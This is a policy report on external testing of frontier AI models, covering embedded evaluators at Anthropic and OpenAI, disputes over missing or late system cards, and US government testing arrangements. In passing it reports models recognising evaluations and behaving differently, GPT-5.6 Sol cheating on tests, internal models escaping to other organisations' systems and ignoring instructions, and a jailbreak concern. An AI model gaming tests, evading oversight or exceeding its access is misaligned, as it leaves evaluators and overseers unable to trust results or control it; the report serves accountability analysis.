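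OpenAI kept considerable control over what testers could publish. The contract extracts in its 2025 post required testers to submit their publications for review and written approval, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said the reviews protected confidential information and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on a test's result. METR nevertheless attached a note on independence to its GPT-5.6 Sol report, explaining that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The log should record who could block publication, because a favourable report is weaker evidence if the developer could have stopped an unfavourable one.

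METR has also tried assessing companies instead of individual models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information on how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies approved what METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

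METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outside review can reveal disagreements an assessor would miss by relying on the company's report alone. METR (2026) wrote that the company's own evidence in its February 2026 report would probably not have persuaded METR that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. However, it disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

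This kind of scrutiny is spread unevenly across companies. METR's public list of updates contains eight reviews or tests of named companies between March and early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. Only two of the eight evaluate a particular model before release, and the rest examine risk reports or systems for monitoring AI agents. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the four-company exercise, but a log limited to model releases would probably miss most of what METR now does.

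Money is less of a constraint for METR than it was. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Other evaluators face rising costs. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Funding can't end evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access to their models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

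### Embedded evaluators

To reduce that dependence, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. Evaluators with this access are usually called embedded, because they work inside the company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training and internal use. By the end of November, Anthropic had done more than OpenAI to keep the promise.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reported that the team had company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but could ask for the removal of a few kinds of information, such as customer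 data and details of model architecture. METR could describe each removal in general terms and say whether it thought the removal was justified.

METR published its first large assessment of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were intended to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories reported in October. Those narrower terms may apply only to later work, so an assessor should check the next report for signs that they were applied.

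Anthropic's promise also extended an existing relationship with METR. That doesn't make the access less real, but it does make the promise slightly weaker evidence of a sudden change than its date suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR's investigation took eleven weeks, so it must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei made the promise. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

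Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator, which is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

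OpenAI took longer and offered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the developer to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares their terms with those of Anthropic's evaluators.

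| Evaluator and host | Access | Period | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six researchers | Announced 15 October | Redactions, extensive in the November report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Below METR's, which alone has the highest level | Not stated | Anthropic says reporting standards are unsettled |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training data; approved staff | Six people for four months | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
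| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models; selected alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

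Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant the lab's requests for more access. Transluce did win some protections. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, it can report which requests the company refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

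Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reposting NPR). The reply has some merit for a first pilot, but Altman had already set a standard by promising "employee-level" access, which is easy to compare with what employees can see.

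*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and says the pilots might satisfy the voluntary accord that OpenAI signed at the White House, but judges that they do not meet Altman's pledge. That assessment seems about right. The pilots still improve on what came before. Apollo will have four months, while the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

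None of these arrangements yet meets the proposal in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest. Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, and neither will finish before 2027, so an assessor should record their work as agreed but not yet delivered. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, but their rows should stay blank until an evaluator confirms that it has access.

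### The proposed standards body

A shared body could apply the same tests to every developer, whereas individual contracts let each developer choose its own examiner and terms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, citing a CNN story, that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested instead that leading developers, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models.

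Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the financial body, which can fine or expel them, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary club as soon as it failed a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted common standards of measurement, channels for reporting failures and a duty to fix them.

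The September account does not describe a working institution. An assessor should treat the body as a proposal until it has a membership list, a published test and at least one result that a member would have preferred to avoid. Even then, its independence would depend on who paid for it and who chose the tests.

### Models in use before their release

Testing a model before its public launch is too late if the developer is already using it internally. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test reached other organisations' systems, drew attention to this problem. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledged running the models without safeguards that they use on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

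OpenAI disclosed another case the same month, involving an unreleased model that had ignored its instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the company withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then brought it back. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the model when no law required it. But it appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicising the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning any misbehaviour. An outsider could have added a row for the model in May, when it made headlines, but would not have known about the incident.

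Anthropic's unreleased models raise the same difficulty, although no incident was involved. The Indian Express reported that METR had identified three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they leave little doubt that employees were using an unreleased model for serious work.

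Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses some of the most severe risks. Long before any customer uses a model, for example, it could interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, which tests of the model alone can't measure.

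Each model should therefore get a row in the log when it finishes training, or as soon as outsiders learn that it exists, with the release date left blank. The most useful number would be the time from first internal use to the first dangerous-capability test, which is negative if the developer tested first. Outsiders can't yet calculate this for most models, but embedded evaluators could publish it without revealing much that would help a competitor.

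The little evidence available suggests that a norm of testing models before internal deployment is only now forming. In 2023, hardly any developer had put this norm in writing. By 2026, four large developers had let METR examine internal models in an exercise separate from any release, and OpenAI had agreed to let assessors study models during training.

### When models recognise the test

A developer can fill in every field of the log while its tests become less informative. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's work with OpenAI, which demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. Good behaviour in a test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. Models can also cheat on tests, which makes even measurements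 of their abilities unreliable.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

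METR's external test of GPT-5.6 Sol was good by the usual measures. METR, an independent group, had access before general release to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, and it published its findings. But it could not give a dependable figure for the ability it had set out to measure. A log that recorded only access and publication would still score GPT-5.6 Sol above GPT-4. The log should also record whether the testers think their results can support a decision to release the model.

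## Recording how others react to breaches

A release log can show that a system card came out three weeks late, but not whether anyone objected. An assessor should therefore open a separate record for each alleged breach and keep it open for at least a year, because developers sometimes give their most informative answer months after the release.

The record has six entries: what the developer had promised, what it did, who objected, what they lost or risked by objecting, how the developer answered, and whether it changed course. The assessor should copy the promise word for word, since many disputes depend on a single phrase. The fourth entry matters because an employee who criticises their own employer may be risking a career, while a campaigner who criticises a company is only doing their job. The last entry should record separately whether the developer repaired the breach and whether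 it repeated it, since a developer can publish a missing document and still do the same thing at its next release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three promises that seemed to apply. Google had promised the White House that it would report on major releases. In 2023 it had also accepted the G7's voluntary code of conduct, which likewise asks for public reporting. At Seoul it agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in assessing its models' risks.

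Google's explanation changed over the following weeks. On 2 April it said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

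The first objections came from journalists and policy experts. Transformer described the release as one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had made the promises voluntarily. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

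In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, announced a protest for 30 June. On 29 August it published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name outside testers and the dates of their work, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

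Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. It also gave TIME the names of three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its release.

That admission is more damaging than the late card. The promises that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that publishing one eventually was enough. Google would find it harder to argue that it kept the Seoul promise to explain governments' role, because journalists asked about this directly in April and Google took almost five months to answer.

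On the ladder of responses, "forthcoming" is an excuse and "experimental" is a reinterpretation. The lowest rung, denial, is for false claims about facts. "Inaccurate" does not belong there, because nothing in these accounts shows that Google lied about its tests. Google eventually supplied the missing documents and some of the names, but in its replies it did not accept the parliamentarians' definition of deployment or their request for a timetable. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, found that civil society groups were still worried a month later about how Google released new models.

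### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report. Nolan reported that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

OpenAI had a reasonable case. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to a 2023 OpenAI post that, like the White House commitments, covered only models beyond the current industry frontier. The spokesperson also cited the new Preparedness Framework, which focuses on deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

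But OpenAI had published reports for earlier fine-tuned models, so outsiders expected one for GPT-4.1. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, ran its own tests instead. It built a financial-advice chatbot using safety instructions it had already tried on an older model, GPT-4o, and tested it on more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

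The test measured how well a customer's chatbot kept to its instructions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a severe danger. Some of the difference also came from reusing old instructions. SplxAI got better results after spending four or five hours writing new ones with OpenAI's guidance.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the revised framework, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He also thought it better for OpenAI to delete a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He mainly wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from a commitment.

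OpenAI's answer at most reinterpreted its promise, and an assessor should mark the breach itself as doubtful. If the promise never covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI had only stopped following its usual practice, though that still matters to anyone who had taken the practice as evidence of a norm.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. The company had not publicly joined the White House commitments, but it had signed at Seoul. It did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

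This time researchers at rival companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have warranted more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such documentation, according to Futurism.

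Of the five episodes, this one is the best evidence of a norm among developers, because both men were appealing to a standard they expected every developer to meet. But they risked little by objecting, since criticising a competitor's safety makes one's own employer look better. Barak did invite the reply that OpenAI had declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 three months earlier.

xAI was not silent about everything. In the same month it apologised for antisemitic posts by an earlier version of Grok. It also explained why Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions, and published its changes to the model's instructions. The company responded quickly to misbehaviour that users could see, but not to questions about a document they couldn't.

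xAI published its first model card in August, along with a fuller safety framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the card disappointing and said the framework would do very little to reduce risk. The ladder has no rung for silence, so an assessor should write only "no answer". Publishing the card suggests that xAI accepted the practice to some extent, though perhaps only because its competitors had cards.

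### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment when the company used a model at that level internally. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system for monitoring internal use, but acknowledges that it was not an adequate safeguard against misalignment because it reviewed the model's actions only after the fact.

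In a note in the same section, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model had this ability, but said it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

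The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts had confirmed the results of the substitute tests, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

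The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI's own system card reports that US government testers found GPT-5.3-Codex still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Human experts took part in that testing, so it doesn't prove that the model could work alone for that long, but it gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence.

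OpenAI deserves some credit for raising the problem itself on the day of release, since a company that didn't care about its framework could have said nothing. But this is still a clear reinterpretation, because OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its own favour and promised to correct the text later, when it could have done so before the launch.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which the framework requires a halt. OpenAI did not answer but promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the definition of "Critical" left room for dispute,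 because it refers to software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI's pause and tighter monitoring that summer followed an attack by its own agents, so February's critics deserve little of the credit.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", and Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

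A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

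That is a reasonable inference, but "core intelligence" is a marketing phrase and doesn't establish which model was running. If Google's first answer was true, Google was reinterpreting what counts as a new model. If it was false, it was close to denial, because it misstated a fact the safety case depended on. An assessor should record both possibilities and ask Google which model Deep Think was using on 12 February.

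### Whether objections are fading

| Episode | Main objectors | Developer's answer | What the developer supplied later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Policy experts, campaigners, 60 parliamentarians | Excuse, then reinterpretation | Card after 22 days; some testers' names after five months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | A testing company, a former employee | Reinterpretation, with a plausible case | OpenAI said it would not publish a report |
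| Grok 4, July 2025 | Researchers at two rivals | No answer about the card | Card in August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A watchdog, an advocacy group, a former employee | Reinterpretation | Promise of clearer wording; tighter monitoring after the July attack |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | A watchdog | Reinterpretation, or possibly denial | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |

Most developers argued that their duty to publish or to follow their framework did not cover the release in question, because it was experimental, not at the frontier, not autonomous enough, or not a new model. These arguments narrow the duty's scope, but no developer denied having the duty. Critics rejected all of these readings but could not stop a release, so the developers acted on their own interpretations.

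Google faced objections from 60 parliamentarians in 2025 and, as far as these accounts show, from one watchdog in 2026. The second gap lasted only a week and was much harder to notice, so the smaller response may not reflect fatigue. The objections to GPT-5.3-Codex were more serious than those of 2025 because they alleged a breach of the law, and the same critics returned five months later with sharper questions. Five selected cases can't establish a trend, but these don't show objections steadily weakening.

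Developers usually did publish a card when they clearly owed one. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and, according to TIME, also published its report 22 days late. The expectation that developers will publish a card seems to have lasted better than the expectation that they will do so on time. But late publication doesn't prove that criticism worked. A week before Nolan and Kahn published their article, Google had already said that Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was coming.

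Other developers' reactions are the weakest part of the record. Only Grok 4 drew criticism from researchers at rival developers, and they posted as individuals. Most objections came from campaigners, policy experts and journalists. The illustrative "moderate" score for peer reaction in late 2026 should therefore go back to "low" unless a fuller record shows otherwise.

### Who gets noticed

Some developers attract more scrutiny than others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too, but focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. None of the five episodes involves Anthropic, which may reflect better conduct or a reputation that leads critics to focus on other companies. Fortune (2026) observed in September that most public criticism had fallen on OpenAI.

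One Fortune reporter, Beatrice Nolan, wrote or co-wrote much of the coverage of four of the five episodes. If she had covered another subject, less would be on record, but the developers would have behaved no better. An assessor should check every frontier release for a late or missing card, including those that no journalist covered.

Silence about a breach is hard to interpret because outsiders may not have known about it. They could not have objected in April 2025 to the UK institute's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google did not disclose it until August. The record should therefore include the date when each fact became public.

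Rivals' objections need a different correction. The assessor should check whether the objector's own company follows the standard and whether the objector also criticises that company. Marks's case allows an unusual comparison. He criticised a competitor in 2025, and in September 2026 he publicly supported some of the claims of a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest.

### Resignations over safety

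That colleague was Jacob Coxon, an engineer who announced his resignation on X and called for a pause in AI development. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

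Resigning is usually better evidence that someone means their objection than signing a letter, because it means giving up a salary and often shares. Employees who criticize their company and stay can also be taking a risk, but Hubinger and Marks probably risked less than it seems. Anthropic's leaders have long said that AI could be catastrophic, so agreeing in public did not contradict company policy.

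Coxon thought the whole industry was moving too fast and was not objecting to a particular breach. His objection bears on the norm of stopping at a threshold, but it is little evidence of whether developers still publish their test results. An assessor should record a resignation under a specific norm only if the person identifies the promise that the company broke. Coxon resigned after getting advice from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, so the two departures are not entirely independent evidence.

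Counting resignations is not much use without knowing how many people left for other reasons and how fast the companies were growing. Staff who object may also leave quietly. And if the people who care most about a norm resign, each departure is evidence of support for the norm but also reduces that support inside the company.

The effect of Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack on outsiders is easier to see. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks they did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. The Associated Press reports that the companies used the attention to highlight their own safety work shortly before selling shares to the public. Kokotajlo complained that the companies' talk of slowing down was weakening the political will to act.

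### What opinion polls can add

Public support for AI safety rules appears broad. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin reported that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep these rules even if they slow development. He also reported that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

Wiblin gives neither the wording of the questions nor the size and make-up of the samples, so an assessor should treat these figures as leads and find the original questionnaires before using them. The wording could matter a lot, because a question about "keeping" rules implies that rules already exist, and people may be more willing to keep a rule than to add one. Mentioning slower development makes the question more demanding than asking whether AI should be safe, but respondents still don't have to give anything up. Neither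 result is about testing models before release, so neither directly measures support for any of the five norms.

Even an excellent public poll would be weak evidence of a norm among developers. Four in five Americans could want safety rules while every AI company regarded them as a nuisance. Few people would notice a missing system card, so the public can't do much to punish the developer responsible. Simmons and Jo count the public among a norm's secondary addressees, so a poll can help show how broad the support is, but it shouldn't raise the scores for developers' statements or conduct.

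Public opinion is better evidence when a developer treats it as a reason to act. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". An assessor should record that as a statement of obligation and check whether OpenAI's next system card arrives on time.

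## How governments have treated testing

At Bletchley, governments accepted their own duty to ensure that someone outside the companies that develop frontier models evaluates them. An assessor can judge whether governments have met this duty in the same way as for a developer, by comparing what they promised or ordered with what they then did. The American government matters most because most leading developers are American. Since January 2025 it has repealed a reporting duty, extended its testing agreements to more companies, and told its own testers to pause their public reports.

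### The reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of that year's voluntary promises compulsory. Companies training the largest models had to notify the government and send it the results of their red-team tests. Models did not have to pass any test, and the results were not made public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, describes the revocation as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation.

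The repeal in January 2025 weakened the norm's formal backing by ending the government's right to see developers' own test results, but the government could still test some models itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give federal testers access to major new models before and after release, and those agreements continued. From the start, however, they did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

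### One institute with three names

The federal government's AI testers work at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Their office began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

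The first renaming came with a new purpose. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to evaluate and enhance American innovation and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second renaming seems to have changed little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats parts of the Commerce Department's 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

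The office's changes of leadership show its standing better than its changes of name. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then took over as acting head, according to a letter in which the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the turnover (Khanna, 2026). The office still had no permanent director in November.

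Yet the office gained access to more companies during Fall's short term. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before release. These raised the number of companies with agreements from two to five. Officials had also renegotiated the earlier two, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the web section describing the three new agreements and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation.

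### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different route for government testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
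3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The section also states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. Some news reports wrongly said that developers "must" offer their models.

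Trump's AI cybersecurity order made testing a presidential policy instead of an arrangement run by one small office. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, though that overlooks the May agreements. The order also covers fewer dangers than the 2023 order did. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. It also warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the 30 days are too short.

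Another weakness is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Either change would leave the benchmarks secret.

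The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August it presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration then decided not to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework only from Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and the other reporting she cites. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said it had not clearly defined either condition. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to act on a bad result. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models,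 whose parameters anyone can download. That would exclude most of the Chinese models that worry US officials.

While the government reviews a model, the company would reportedly hold it in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If this is accurate, the framework restricts internal deployment, though only during the review, and would go further than most developers' own promises.

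Both supporters and opponents of heavier regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook only tech companies could read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that the arrangement's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. That is a good reason to classify the test questions but a poor one to withhold the definition of a covered model, because the definition would tell an attacker very little.

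### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, its most capable model for cybersecurity. The Commerce Department barred it from giving either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

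Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, which would bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in certain cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the government's action as the first known use of export-control authority of this kind.

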